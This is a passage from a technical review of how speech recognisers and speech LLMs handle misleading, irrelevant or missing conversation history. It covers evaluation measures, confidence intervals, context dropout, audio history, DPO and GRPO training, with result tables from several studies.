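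An evaluator can detect whether a model ignores its context by reporting both the benefit of correct context and the harm from misleading context, each relative to the same model with an empty prompt. A robust recogniser has a large benefit and little harm. The table shows both for four models, in percentage points. A negative harm means a slight improvement.

| Model | Measure | Correct context | Benefit | Misleading context | Harm |
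|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | WER | Transcript of the utterance | 0.06 | Wrong subject | −0.03 |
| Speech LLaMA | WER | Real title and description | 0.76 | Random words | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Entity recall | Earlier turn with the right term | 21.6 | Irrelevant turn | 5.6 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | Entity recall | Earlier turn with the right term | 26.0 | Irrelevant turn | 4.0 |

Whisper-small has the lowest harm in the table and almost no benefit. Each row shows whether the model uses its context at all, but the rows cannot be ranked because the recordings, prompts and measures differ.

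ProfASR-Bench supports only a narrow conclusion. Its abstract says that prompts have little effect on both Whisper and Qwen-Omni, but the paper tabulates their effect only for Whisper-small, which is not a speech LLM. Other researchers found that genuine video descriptions more than doubled Qwen2.5-Omni's WER on academic talks, so the Whisper-small results are a poor guide to how Qwen-Omni models respond to context. The paper also assumes that the confidence intervals overlap but does not report them.

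An evaluator should also confirm that the context reached the model before concluding that the model ignores it. After finding no effect on WER, Cochran and colleagues traced the prompts through their software to both commercial services. They also found that some words appeared in the transcripts only when the full prompt contained them. The prompt had therefore reached the models and changed their output, but too little to affect the overall WER.

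### Small test sets

On the 250 terms of MM-ContextASR Bench, irrelevant history lowered Qwen3-Omni's entity recall from 74.0% to 68.4%, a net loss of 14 terms. The model may have lost only 14 terms, or it may have lost many more while recognizing others that it had missed without the history.

Let b be the number of terms that the model gets right only without the history, and c the number that it gets right only with it. For n terms, the estimated loss is (b − c)/n, and an approximate 95% interval is

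(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The table applies this formula to three invented cases, each with a net loss of 14 terms out of 250.

| Lost with irrelevant history | Gained with irrelevant history | Loss in recall, 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 2.7 to 8.5 |
| 32 | 18 | 0.1 to 11.1 |
| 57 | 43 | −2.2 to 13.4 |

The harm is clear in the first case, although its size is uncertain, but in the last case the data are compatible with no harm. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but anyone with the transcripts could count b and c and calculate them.

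Detecting small differences between defences requires much larger tests. If a change of context alters the result for a fifth of all terms, in one direction or the other, an evaluator would need about 1,900 terms to estimate the net effect to within 2 percentage points. Pairing each of the 250 recordings with several irrelevant histories would reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of text. It would not make up for having only 250 recordings, because repeated tests of one term are not independent.

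## Training on imperfect, missing and spoken history

A recogniser trained only on correct, relevant history doesn't learn to discount history that is wrong or irrelevant. Developers can change this by altering the history in the training examples while keeping the target transcripts correct. Replacing the human transcripts of earlier turns with another recogniser's output teaches the model to allow for errors in the history. Deleting the history at random also teaches it to transcribe from the audio alone. Keeping the audio of earlier turns lets it learn to check an earlier word against its sound.

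### The training loss and the dropout rule

For utterance k of a recording, let Xₖ be the audio, Yₖ the correct transcript, Cₖ the history and P the wording of the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *From Oracle to Noisy Context* minimises the loss

L = −Σₖ log p(Yₖ | Xₖ, Cₖ, P).

The loss falls as the model gives the correct transcripts a higher probability. In the invented call to the clinic, the patient says "Thole" in the second turn. From the sound alone, the model would give that name a probability of 0.60, but the "Toll" in the history lowers it to 0.27. The word therefore adds −ln 0.27, or 1.31, to the loss instead of 0.51. Training thus teaches the model to give the history less weight in such cases, but only if the training data contain them. Data with oracle history don't, because that history has no errors.

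Guo and colleagues created such cases by transcribing the training talks with Whisper large-v3 and using its output as the history. The finished system uses its own output instead, so the errors in its history may differ from those in training. The researchers list their reliance on a single outside recogniser as a limitation.

Context dropout replaces Cₖ in the loss with

C̃ₖ = ∅ with probability p, and Cₖ with probability 1 − p.

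Guo and colleagues set p to 0.5. The rule deletes the whole history or none of it, and leaves the audio unchanged.

The technique comes from conversational speech translation, where researchers found that a system trained with the correct previous sentence came to depend on it. On Spanish telephone calls, a system that never had context scored 29.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). The system trained with context scored 31.3 when it had the previous sentence but only 29.3 when it did not. Deleting that sentence from 20% of training examples lowered the score with context to 31.0 but raised the score without it to 30.1. The researchers tried rates from 20% to 70%, and 20% worked best.

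### Results on recorded talks

The table gives the WER of each model on TED talks when its own transcripts served as history. Without history, the WER was 7.89%.

| Earlier utterances (N) | Trained on correct history, no dropout | Trained on correct history, dropout | Trained on Whisper history, no dropout | Trained on Whisper history, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85 | 7.47 | 5.62 | 7.21 |
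| 2 | 6.89 | 5.59 | 8.15 | 5.47 |
| 3 | 7.05 | 12.62 | 10.06 | 7.87 |
| 4 | 7.74 | 10.87 | 87.37 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 10.34 | 8.19 | 135.57 | 8.50 |

Without dropout, training on Whisper's transcripts was an unreliable defence. It gave a slightly better result than training on correct history when the history was one utterance long, but a worse result at every other length. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the noisy history or relies on it too heavily.

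The two most extreme failures, which probably came from repetitions passed from one utterance to the next, did not recur on LibriSpeech audiobooks. There, the same models had average WERs of 7.74% and 7.73%, slightly lower than those of the corresponding models trained on correct history. Whisper's transcripts may contain few repetitions of this kind, in which case training included few examples of recovering from one.

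Adding dropout to Whisper history prevented these collapses and lowered the WER at every history length of two or more utterances. But the combination beat training on correct history without dropout only with two and five earlier utterances. With one, three and four, its WER was higher by 1.36, 0.82 and 0.07 points. Its best WER, 5.47%, was only 0.12 points below the best from correct history with dropout. On LibriSpeech, the two-utterance model with both defences had an average WER of 7.32%, compared with 7.31% without any history.

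### Why dropout sometimes does harm

Dropout raised the WER of the three-utterance model trained on correct history from 7.05% to 12.62%, possibly because it halved the number of examples from which the model could learn to handle a long prompt. But the smaller number of examples cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because dropout improved the corresponding five-utterance model. Guo and colleagues tested only one dropout rate, and results from speech translation suggest a lower one might work better.

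A few transcripts with long runs of invented words could also account for much of the increase. In a 30,000-word test, ten transcripts with 150 invented words each would raise the WER by 5 points. On LibriSpeech, where such transcripts may have been rarer, dropout raised this model's WER by only 0.25 points. Dropout also raised the WER on TED talks from 7.35% to 10.42% when the history was correct, so errors passed from one utterance to the next are not the full explanation.

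The difference might even come from chance in training, since two runs of the same method can start from different random weights or process the examples in a different order. The paper reports one result for each setting and mentions no repeated runs. It describes models trained on correct history as structurally unstable because dropout helps them at some lengths and harms them at others, but with one run per setting, that pattern could also be due to chance. Several runs of each setting would show how much the results vary.

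Large and consistent effects are still informative. With Whisper history of two or more utterances, dropout lowered the WER in all four comparisons, by at least 2.19 points. If dropout had no effect, it would lower the WER in all four by chance only one time in 16. With correct training history, dropout lowered the WER at two history lengths and raised it at three, which does not establish an effect in either direction.

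Dropout did not reliably protect the models against irrelevant text. When random text replaced the history, the models with dropout had a higher WER than those without it in seven of ten comparisons, although one of those differences was only 0.02 points. Dropout may offer little protection because every training example contains either a genuine history or none, so the model is not trained to ignore unrelated text. With Whisper history, two earlier utterances and dropout, the WER was 7.93% with random text and 5.47% with the usual history.

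A simpler model, trained without dropout on one earlier utterance transcribed by Whisper, did better in that test. Its WER with random text was 6.27%, the lowest of any model before preference-based training. With its own transcripts as history, its WER was 5.62%, 0.15 points above the best model's, and on LibriSpeech it did better than that model (7.07% against 7.32%). These results also come from single runs, but they are some reason to try a shorter history before adding dropout.

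### Making wrong history look like correct history

Lee and colleagues used a method they call context noise representation learning to train their recogniser to undo errors in the dialogue history before those errors reach the transcript. The recogniser's context encoder turns the history into vectors for the decoder. If a history with errors produced the same vectors as the correct version, the errors could not affect the transcript.

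Let a be the encoder's vector for the history with errors and b its vector for the correct history. The training loss is

1 − cos(a, b), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

The loss is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Lee and colleagues first trained the whole recogniser, then applied this training to the context encoder alone.

The researchers needed pairs of correct and mistaken histories. A recogniser makes unusually few errors on its own training recordings, so they divided the training data into ten parts, trained a recogniser on nine, and used it to transcribe the tenth. They repeated this until they had a transcript of every part. The average WER of these transcripts was 6.53%. They discarded any transcript with a WER above 20%, so the encoder was not trained on the worst errors.

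The table gives the WER on the booking dialogues described earlier. In every row except the last, the history consisted of the recogniser's own transcripts and the assistant's replies.

| Histories used to train the context encoder | WER, no added noise (%) | WER, severe noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.39 | 13.33 |
| Correct text with words deleted at random | 7.53 | 13.45 |
| Recognition errors in the last user turn | 7.30 | 12.94 |
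| Recognition errors in all user turns | 7.22 | 12.83 |
| Recognition errors and deleted words | 7.04 | 12.65 |
| No extra training, but correct history at test time | 7.01 | 12.28 |

The best version recovered 92% of the loss caused by errors in the history on the original recordings, and 65% in severe noise. Random deletions helped only when combined with real errors. This suggests that the errors used in training should resemble those a recogniser makes, but some differences between rows are small, and Lee and colleagues also report no repeated runs.

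The encoder can correct a wrong word only if the rest of the history indicates the right one. In this test, the assistant's accurate replies could provide that evidence, but a reply that repeated the error would not. The method also does not directly address irrelevant history, because an accurate transcript of an unrelated turn contains no error to correct.

A speech LLM usually feeds the history directly into the language model, so it has no separate context encoder to train in this way. The closest equivalent is to train the whole model on history that contains errors, paired with correct transcripts. When Lee and colleagues did this, the WER fell from 7.39% to 7.24% on the original recordings but rose from 13.33% to 13.50% in severe noise. They suspect that training every component on noisy data disrupts what the model has already learned.

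Lee and colleagues also silenced about a fifth of the audio in one of every ten training recordings, which encourages the model to use the history more, whereas context dropout has the opposite effect. In severe noise, silencing audio during training lowered the WER from 14.28% to 12.65% for the recogniser with history, but only from 18.02% to 17.61% for the version without it. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) likewise found that models used the context more when trained with words missing from the current sentence. Deleting audio could therefore make a recogniser more vulnerable to misleading history, but Lee and colleagues tested it only with relevant dialogues.

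### History with gaps

Developers can also delete small parts of the history instead of all of it. Peng, Liu and Chng (2025), in *Bi-directional Context-Enhanced Speech Large Language Models for Multilingual Conversational ASR*, did this with a speech LLM for conversations in 11 languages. Its text context contains both the previous turn and the next one. During training, each of these texts has a 50% chance of staying intact. Otherwise, the program removes up to 25% of its characters in total, in one to three pieces at random positions.

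In use, the model first transcribes every turn without context, then transcribes each turn again with the first drafts of the neighbouring turns as context. A word misheard in one draft can affect the final transcripts of the turns on either side, but it cannot spread further, because the drafts were written without context. The speech-translation researchers compared this arrangement with one in which each translation became context for the next. On the Spanish calls, their system scored 30.7 with independent drafts and 30.2 with chained translations. However, the system has to process all speech twice. With Peng and colleagues' design, it must also wait for the next turn, which makes it unsuitable for live captions.

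The table gives the average error rate, which combines words and characters according to the language.

| Training | Context at test time | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | None | 14.87 |
| With previous and next turns | None | 13.84 |
| With previous and next turns | Draft transcripts | 13.56 |
| With previous and next turns | Correct transcripts | 13.16 |

Most of the 1.31-point improvement appeared even without context at test time. Peng and colleagues suggest that the variety of prompts in training reduced overfitting. The model also had twice as many training examples, since each recording appeared once with context and once without. The draft transcripts contributed only 0.28 points, about 40% of what correct transcripts would have given. That gain was fairly consistent, with the error rate falling in 12 of the 15 languages and English accents, staying the same in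 one and rising slightly in two.

Peng and colleagues did not train a version without the gaps, so it is unclear how much the gaps contributed. A gap also poses a different problem from a wrong word, because it may remove a useful name but seldom puts a plausible false one in its place. The researchers did not test irrelevant context either.

### Fine-tuning on dialogues with deliberate errors

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-2-mini on about 873,000 dialogues built around 175,000 Mandarin names and specialist terms. Each term appeared in all five situations from their benchmark, so the training data included irrelevant history, corrected errors and repeated errors. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each form of history, and another without history.

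The table gives Qwen3-Omni's entity recall. In the columns with audio, the model received the recording of the user's earlier question. The assistant's reply was always text.

| Previous turn | Released model, text (%) | Fine-tuned, text (%) | Fine-tuned, audio (%) | Fine-tuned, audio and text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 68.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 75.6 |
| Same subject, term absent | 74.0 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
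| Correct mention | 95.6 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Corrected error | 96.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Repeated error | 67.6 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |

The version fine-tuned without history recognized 76.8% of the 250 terms correctly. The model trained with history recognized one more term than that when the text history contained a repeated error, and one fewer when the text history was irrelevant. The harm from both had almost disappeared, and correct mentions still helped.

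Even so, the repeated error appears to have cancelled a gain of about 6 points, since a history on the same subject that did not mention the term raised recall to 83.2%. The corresponding difference for the released model was 6.4 points. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught Qwen3-Omni to use the subject of the conversation more than to reject a wrong term. Step-Audio-2-mini shows a different pattern, with recall after fine-tuning of 76.0% with the same subject and 77.4% with a repeated error. (The second figure must be slightly wrong, since no whole number of terms out of 250 gives 77.4%.) Irrelevant text still lowered the fine-tuned Step-Audio-2-mini's recall by 2 points compared with using no history.

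The training and test data were generated in the same way, which limits what these results show about real conversations. Li and colleagues kept the test terms out of training, but they used the same language model to write both sets of dialogues, the same synthesiser to produce the speech, and the same rule to create the errors. That rule changes one character of a real term, and the result may often not be a real name. A model could learn to repair such names without learning to choose between two real ones, such as "Thole" and "Toll".

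The mixture of situations is also artificial, because when the earlier transcript and the assistant's reply agreed on a term in training, that term was wrong half the time. A good recogniser would make such errors much less often, so a model trained on this mixture could learn to rely too little on accurate history. The high recall after a correct mention suggests that this did not happen on the benchmark, but the benchmark uses the same kinds of error as the training data. A test on conversations with natural recognition errors would be more informative.

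### Keeping the earlier audio

A transcript preserves the recogniser's decision about a word but not the sound it was based on. If the recogniser wrote "Toll", the text does not show that the patient may have said "Thole". Keeping the earlier audio lets the model compare it with the current recording and reconsider that decision.

In the benchmark, earlier audio helped most where the text was most misleading. After a repeated error, Qwen3-Omni's recall was 82.4% with audio and text, 5.2 points higher than with text alone and 5.6 points higher than the version fine-tuned without history. Step-Audio-2-mini's recall rose to 82.0%, 9.2 points higher than its version without history. The assistant's reply still contained the wrong term in all these tests, so the audio helped the models overcome the misleading text. Audio made little difference when the history was irrelevant and didn't mention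 the term.

The released models could not use the audio in this way. After a repeated error, Qwen3-Omni's recall before fine-tuning was 71.6% with audio and text history, below the 74.0% without history. Simply adding earlier recordings to an existing model's prompt is therefore unlikely to give the same protection.

The comparison may also be easier on the benchmark than in practice, because the recordings are clean synthetic speech and the earlier question contains a clear pronunciation of the term. In the invented call to the clinic, a lorry masked the start of the name, so the audio of that turn would be much weaker evidence. Audio also cannot determine the spelling when the right and wrong characters sound the same.

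Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni separately for each of the three collections of human speech described earlier. The history was again another utterance by the same speaker. The table gives the character error rates after fine-tuning.

| Test speech | No history (%) | Text (%) | Audio (%) | Audio and text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin with regional accents | 4.51 | 4.40 | 4.19 | 4.17 |
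| Cantonese | 4.89 | 4.14 | 3.83 | 3.74 |
| Meetings with overlapping speakers | 30.25 | 29.60 | 24.59 | 24.80 |

Text from the same speaker increased the released model's error rate on all three collections, but not the fine-tuned model's. Adding the earlier audio lowered the error rate further, most of all in the meetings, where the earlier recording shows the model whose voice to transcribe. These results show that earlier audio helps the model recognise accents and voices, but not whether it corrects errors in the text, because the transcripts were accurate.

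Before speech LLMs became common, Wei and colleagues had used earlier speech as context to avoid carrying errors forward. They trained one part of their recogniser on both the audio and the correct text of conversations, sometimes hiding all of the text or all of the audio. This part learned to extract a sentence's content from its sound, and in use it received only audio. Another component compressed the earlier sentences into a fixed-length summary. With three earlier sentences, a version that used audio in this way had a character error rate of 15.3% on Mandarin conversations, compared with 17.2% for a version that used text.

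Audio history is harder to use when it is longer. When Wei and colleagues gave the decoder uncompressed information from three earlier sentences through an additional attention layer, the error rate was 21.7%, compared with 14.8% for one sentence. It was 16.2% when they added the information only at the decoder's output. A speech LLM also processes its history through attention, and audio takes up more of the prompt than text. Ten seconds of speech become 125 vectors in Qwen3-ASR, while the transcript might need about 40 tokens. Li and colleagues used only the last turn, so their results do not show whether the advantage of audio holds in longer conversations.

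## Preference-based training

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model the correct transcript of each recording, but not the wrong transcripts it tends to produce. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of correct and wrong transcripts, raising the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one. Guo and colleagues applied DPO to models they had already fine-tuned on imperfect history, because a small number of failures remained. DPO lowered the WER with irrelevant history in all ten configurations they tested. It is less clear whether the models became more resistant to misleading text, because better transcription in general could produce much the same result.

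### From a failure to a training example

Guo and colleagues used their best fine-tuned model to transcribe the training talks and kept the utterances on which its WER exceeded 20%. For each utterance, they paired the human transcript, Y⁺, with the model's own transcript, Y⁻, given the same audio X, history C and instruction P. They then froze the fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference, and trained a second LoRA adapter on top of it.

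Let π_θ be the probabilities of the model in training and π_r those of the reference. Each model has a log-likelihood gap between the two transcripts:

Δ_θ = log π_θ(Y⁺ | X, C, P) − log π_θ(Y⁻ | X, C, P)

Δ_r = log π_r(Y⁺ | X, C, P) − log π_r(Y⁻ | X, C, P)

The margin is m = β(Δ_θ − Δ_r), and the loss is

L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The number β scales the change in the gap, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.1. At the start of training the two models agree, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln ½, or about 0.69. Suppose the reference model's gap is 2 and training raises the trained model's gap to 6. The margin becomes 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4, and the loss falls to about 0.51.

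For a real hard case, the reference gap is more likely to be negative, since the model chose the wrong transcript. A rise from −2 to 2 would give the same margin and loss, because both depend only on the change in the gap.

The loss therefore does not depend on how probable the correct transcript is in absolute terms. In the example, the log-probability of the correct transcript might fall from −10 to −12 while that of the wrong one falls from −12 to −18. The gap would still grow from 2 to 6, but the correct transcript would become about seven times less probable. The lost probability would go to other transcripts, which may be worse than either. Supervised fine-tuning cannot lower its loss this way, because its loss falls only when the correct transcript becomes more probable.

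### Results with predicted and irrelevant history

The table gives the WER on TED talks for the models trained on Whisper's transcripts with context dropout. "Extra supervised" means a further round of supervised fine-tuning on the same hard cases.

| Earlier utterances (N) | Own history, before DPO | Own history, extra supervised | Own history, after DPO | Random history, before DPO | Random history, after DPO |
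|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.21 | 7.26 | 5.32 | 7.09 | 5.23 |
| 2 | 5.47 | 6.10 | 5.17 | 7.93 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 7.87 | 8.01 | 5.18 | 9.53 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 7.81 | 9.16 | 5.69 | 8.82 | 7.58 |
| 5 | 8.50 | 8.51 | 4.96 | 11.34 | 5.51 |

With two earlier utterances as history, DPO lowered the WER by 0.30 points when the history was the model's own output and by 2.30 points when it was random text. This narrowed the WER gap between the two conditions from 2.46 to 0.46 points.

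More supervised training on the hard cases did not have this effect. It improved none of the five models in the table, and with two utterances it raised the WER from 5.47% to 6.10%. It did improve three of the five models trained without dropout, but DPO did better there too. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that DPO directly compares the correct transcript with the model's error.

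The comparison may favour DPO, however. At inference, the researchers ran the DPO adapter at a quarter of its training strength, and they describe this adjustment only for DPO. If the supervised adapter ran at full strength, a weaker setting might have improved it as well. They also report no results with random history after the extra supervised training, so that training's effect on resistance to irrelevant text is unknown.

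With four earlier utterances, DPO widened the degradation gap from 1.01 to 1.89 points, even though it lowered the WER with random history from 8.82% to 7.58%. The gap grew because the WER with the model's own history fell by 2.12 points, compared with 1.24 points with random history.

If DPO mainly taught the models to give misleading text less weight, it should help more with random history than with their own. It did so with two, three and five utterances, and also in the three models without dropout that had not collapsed before DPO. With one utterance and dropout, DPO improved results by 1.89 points with the model's own history and 1.86 with random history, which looks more like a general gain in accuracy. The test is imperfect because the models' own history also contains errors that a better use of context could reduce, and each figure comes from a single run.

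On LibriSpeech audiobooks, DPO lowered the average WER of all five models from 7.14–8.16% to 6.90–7.05%. All were then below the 7.31% baseline without history, although that baseline may have had less training.

### How strong the second adapter should be

A separate adapter lets a developer change the effect of DPO after training. In *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, the weights in use are

W = W_LLM + (α/r) ΔW_SFT + γ (α/r) ΔW_DPO,

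where W_LLM is the frozen language model and the two ΔW terms are the products of each adapter's small matrices. The rank r is 8 and the scaling constant α is 32, so α/r is 4. During DPO training the strength γ is 1. In use, Guo and colleagues set it to 0.25, which reduces the multiplier on the DPO adapter from 4 to 1.

The table gives the WER on TED talks for the two-utterance model at different strengths, with adapters trained on hard cases above 20% or 30% WER.

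| Strength γ | 20% threshold, own history | 20% threshold, random history | 30% threshold, own history | 30% threshold, random history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no DPO) | 5.47 | 7.93 | 5.47 | 7.93 |
| 0.125 | 5.11 | 5.76 | 5.12 | 6.06 |
| 0.1875 | 5.06 | 5.69 | 5.00 | 5.51 |
| 0.25 | 5.17 | 5.63 | 4.97 | 5.39 |
| 0.375 | 5.55 | 5.73 | 4.97 | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.39 | 8.67 | 5.49 | 5.78 |
| 0.625 | 53.26 | 57.15 | 8.77 | 9.11 |

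With the 20% threshold, the model is already worse at a strength of 0.5 than without DPO, and at 0.625 its WER is above 50%. Guo and colleagues call this reward over-optimisation: the model gets better at the training objective while its transcripts become less accurate. This is possible because the loss can keep falling while the correct transcript becomes less probable. The researchers report no result at γ = 1, the strength at which they trained the adapter, but the trend suggests that the model would be useless there.

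A larger β or fewer training steps might have produced an adapter that works at full strength. Once the margin is large, the loss does little to increase it further, and a larger β produces the same margin with a smaller change in the gap. A margin of 2 requires the gap to change by 20 when β is 0.1, but by only 4 when β is 0.5. The paper gives results only for β = 0.1.

Guo and colleagues tested six thresholds for selecting the hard cases, from 5% to 30%, and say that the best γ remains stable across them. With random history, the best γ was 0.25 at the five lower thresholds and 0.375 at 30%. The 30% setting with a γ of 0.375 gave a WER of 4.97% with the model's own history and 5.20% with random text, both lower than the main results of 5.17% and 5.63%.

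The point at which the model breaks down moved much further. At a strength of 0.5, the WER with the model's own history was 5.49% for the 30% threshold and between 8.27% and 10.26% for the other thresholds. This is probably because a stricter threshold leaves fewer training examples, so the adapter changes less during training. The paper does not give the number of examples or training steps, which would help test this explanation. A strength of 0.25 is thus a reasonable default for this model, but a developer who changes the training data should check it again.

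The researchers also appear to have chosen γ on the evaluation data. TED-LIUM 3 has a separate development set for such decisions, but the paper reports no development-set results for γ. It justifies the choice with the same test results that it reports elsewhere, including those with random history.

For irrelevant text this probably matters little. Any strength from 0.125 to 0.375 gives a WER of 5.63% to 5.76% with random history, far below the original 7.93%. The improvement with the model's own history is less certain, because it is only 0.30 points at the chosen strength, and at 0.375 the WER is 5.55%, slightly worse than without DPO. Guo and colleagues did not pick the best-scoring settings, since the 30% threshold would have given better results on both measures.

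### What the model learns from its mistakes

The hard cases are utterances with many errors. These errors may come from copying a word from the history, but also from an accent, a noisy recording or an unfamiliar name. Some of the human transcripts may also be wrong, and selecting for disagreement between the model's output and the transcript will tend to pick these out. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DPO tends to overfit noisy data and that incorrect preference labels can distort what a model learns.

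The threshold also excludes many errors that misleading context would cause. If the recogniser writes "Toll" for "Thole" in a twenty-word sentence and gets the rest right, the WER is 5% and the sentence does not qualify. The same mistake in a four-word sentence gives a WER of 25%, so the sentence qualifies. DPO therefore trains on wrong names mainly when the utterance is short or contains other errors.

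Even when the history did cause an error, the loss does not distinguish this cause from others. DPO raises the log-likelihood gap between two transcripts, which is the sum of an acoustic term and a context term, without separating the terms. The model could widen the gap by giving more weight to the sound or less to the history, or by making "Thole" more probable in every context.

Some of the gain may come from ending repetitions. The log-probability of a transcript is a sum over its tokens, so the loss is easier to lower when the wrong transcript is long. If the model lowers the log-probability of each token in a 200-token repetition by just 0.1, the gap rises by 20 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. With a single wrong token, the model would have to lower that token's log-probability by 20 to get the same result.

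DPO helped most with the two models that had collapsed without dropout, probably because of such repetitions. It reduced their WERs from 87.37% and 135.57% to 4.93% and 5.34%. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical interviews, where applying DPO to a model's own failures greatly lowered the WER. The paper attributes the gain mainly to eliminating repetition loops, which had left parts of the interviews untranscribed. Guo and colleagues do not report insertions, deletions and substitutions separately, so it is unknown how much of their improvement came from reducing repetitions.

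An ablation, a test that removes or isolates one ingredient of a method, could separate the two explanations. A developer would first transcribe every hard case again with the same audio but no history. If the errors disappear, the history caused them; otherwise, something else did. The developer would then draw the same number of examples from each of these two groups, matched for length and error rate, and train a separate DPO adapter on each set, starting from the same model and using the same number of steps.

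The test would measure both adapters with an empty prompt and with irrelevant history. If the adapter trained on errors caused by history reduces the difference between these conditions much more than the other does, DPO can teach a model to handle misleading context. If both reduce it equally, the gain comes from something that all hard cases have in common. A simpler test would delete the history from every DPO example and train again. If the WER with random history still fell from 7.93% to about 5.6%, the gain would not require examples of misleading history.

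Researchers working on other kinds of input have built training pairs that make the cause of an error explicit. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) addresses models that describe sounds suggested by the video but absent from the soundtrack. It argues that standard DPO, which keeps the sound and video fixed, does not isolate the cause of this error. Its method keeps the video, replaces the soundtrack and asks the model to describe the sound. The preferred answer describes the new soundtrack, and the rejected answer describes what the video shows. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise extends DPO to use both an original input and a distorted version.

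Developers of a speech recogniser could do something similar by keeping the audio and changing the history. For a recording that contains "Thole", they could supply a history that contains "Toll" and use a rejected transcript that is correct except that it has "Toll" in place of "Thole". They would also need examples in which the history is right and the rejected transcript ignores it, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by ignoring all history.

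*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) reports that models trained with existing preference methods often fail to make full use of the input context. The results on TED talks do not rule this out, since a model that ignores history would also show a small degradation gap. With one earlier utterance and dropout, the model after DPO did no better with its own history than with random text. With five utterances, it did 0.55 points better with its own history, which suggests that it still used that history to some extent. Guo and colleagues do not report a test with correct history after DPO, which would show how much of the benefit survives.

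### Training with explicit rewards

DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, in which a slightly wrong transcript and a disastrous one are both simply "rejected". Reinforcement learning instead has the model produce new transcripts during training and gives each a numerical reward. Most recent work on speech recognition uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several transcripts of the same recording, and the training program computes the advantage of each:

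Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes transcripts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four transcripts contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors and the reward is minus the number of errors, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Limiting the size of each update helps keep training stable. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) notes that GRPO with WER as the reward resembles minimum word error rate training, an established technique in speech recognition.

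In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested three rewards: minus the WER, minus the total number of errors, and 1 for a perfect transcript and 0 for any other. They started from two fine-tuned speech LLMs, with language models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the WER reward on recordings from collections they had not used in training.

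| Test speech | 2B, before GRPO (%) | 2B, after GRPO (%) | 8B, before GRPO (%) | 8B, after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 56.0 | 20.0 | 100.26 | 22.16 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 87.88 | 37.59 | 227.98 | 39.69 |

Most of the improvement came from the models inserting fewer words. On the headset recordings, the smaller model's insertions fell from 38.4% to 2.8% of the words spoken, accounting for nearly all of its 36-point improvement in WER. The choice of reward made little difference there, since the all-or-nothing reward gave almost the same WER, 19.95%.

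This study does not test misleading context, because its prompt contains only an instruction to convert speech to text. It is still relevant to the DPO results because it shows that training on a model's own outputs can remove many invented words when there is no text context to copy them from. The lower error rates that Guo and colleagues found with random history could have a similar cause.

### Rewards for listed words

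Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RLBR*, used GRPO to improve a recogniser's use of biasing lists. Their reward for a transcript is

R = −(E + λE_b),

where E is the number of edits needed to turn the transcript into the reference, and E_b counts only the edits to listed words that occur in the reference. They set λ to 5. They also addressed a weakness of GRPO: if every transcript in a group contains the same error, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Adding the human transcript to each group ensures that at least one member is correct.

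The researchers first gave Phi-4-Multimodal supervised training with lists of spoken words and random distractors. The table gives error rates on the harder LibriSpeech test set.

| Distractors on the list | Words | Released model (%) | After supervised training (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Listed | 12.90 | 2.94 | 2.11 |
| 100 | Others | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| 500 | Listed | 52.85 | 5.17 | 3.24 |
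| 500 | Others | 165 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | Listed | 91.91 | 6.41 | 4.04 |
| 1,000 | Others | 245 | 2.47 | 2.49 |

The released model broke down with 500 distractors, but supervised training alone prevented this. GRPO then reduced the remaining errors on listed words by 28% to 37% on this test set, with no noticeable effect on other words. The special weight for listed words, λ, explains only part of that gain. With 500 distractors, a simpler version with λ at 0 reduced the error rate on listed words from 5.17% to 4.06%, and raising λ to 5 lowered it to 3.74%. The rest of the gain came with the finer reward, which counts characters instead of words, and the added human transcripts.

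The reward could make a recogniser more vulnerable to confusable terms. Suppose "Nexus" is on the list and "Texas" is not, and count edits by the word. Writing "Texas" when the speaker said "Nexus" costs 1 + 5, or 6. Writing "Nexus" when the speaker said "Texas" costs only 1, because the extra weight applies only to listed words in the reference. If p is the probability that the speaker said "Nexus", a recogniser that maximises this reward should write it whenever

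6p > 1 − p,

that is, whenever p exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Without the extra weight, the threshold would be 50%.

Ren and colleagues did not test lists with a planted name. Every list in their evaluation contains the rare words that the speaker says, and the distractors are random, so few of them sound like those words. The error rate on other words did not change, which is reassuring for ordinary long lists but is weak evidence about how the model handles a planted name.

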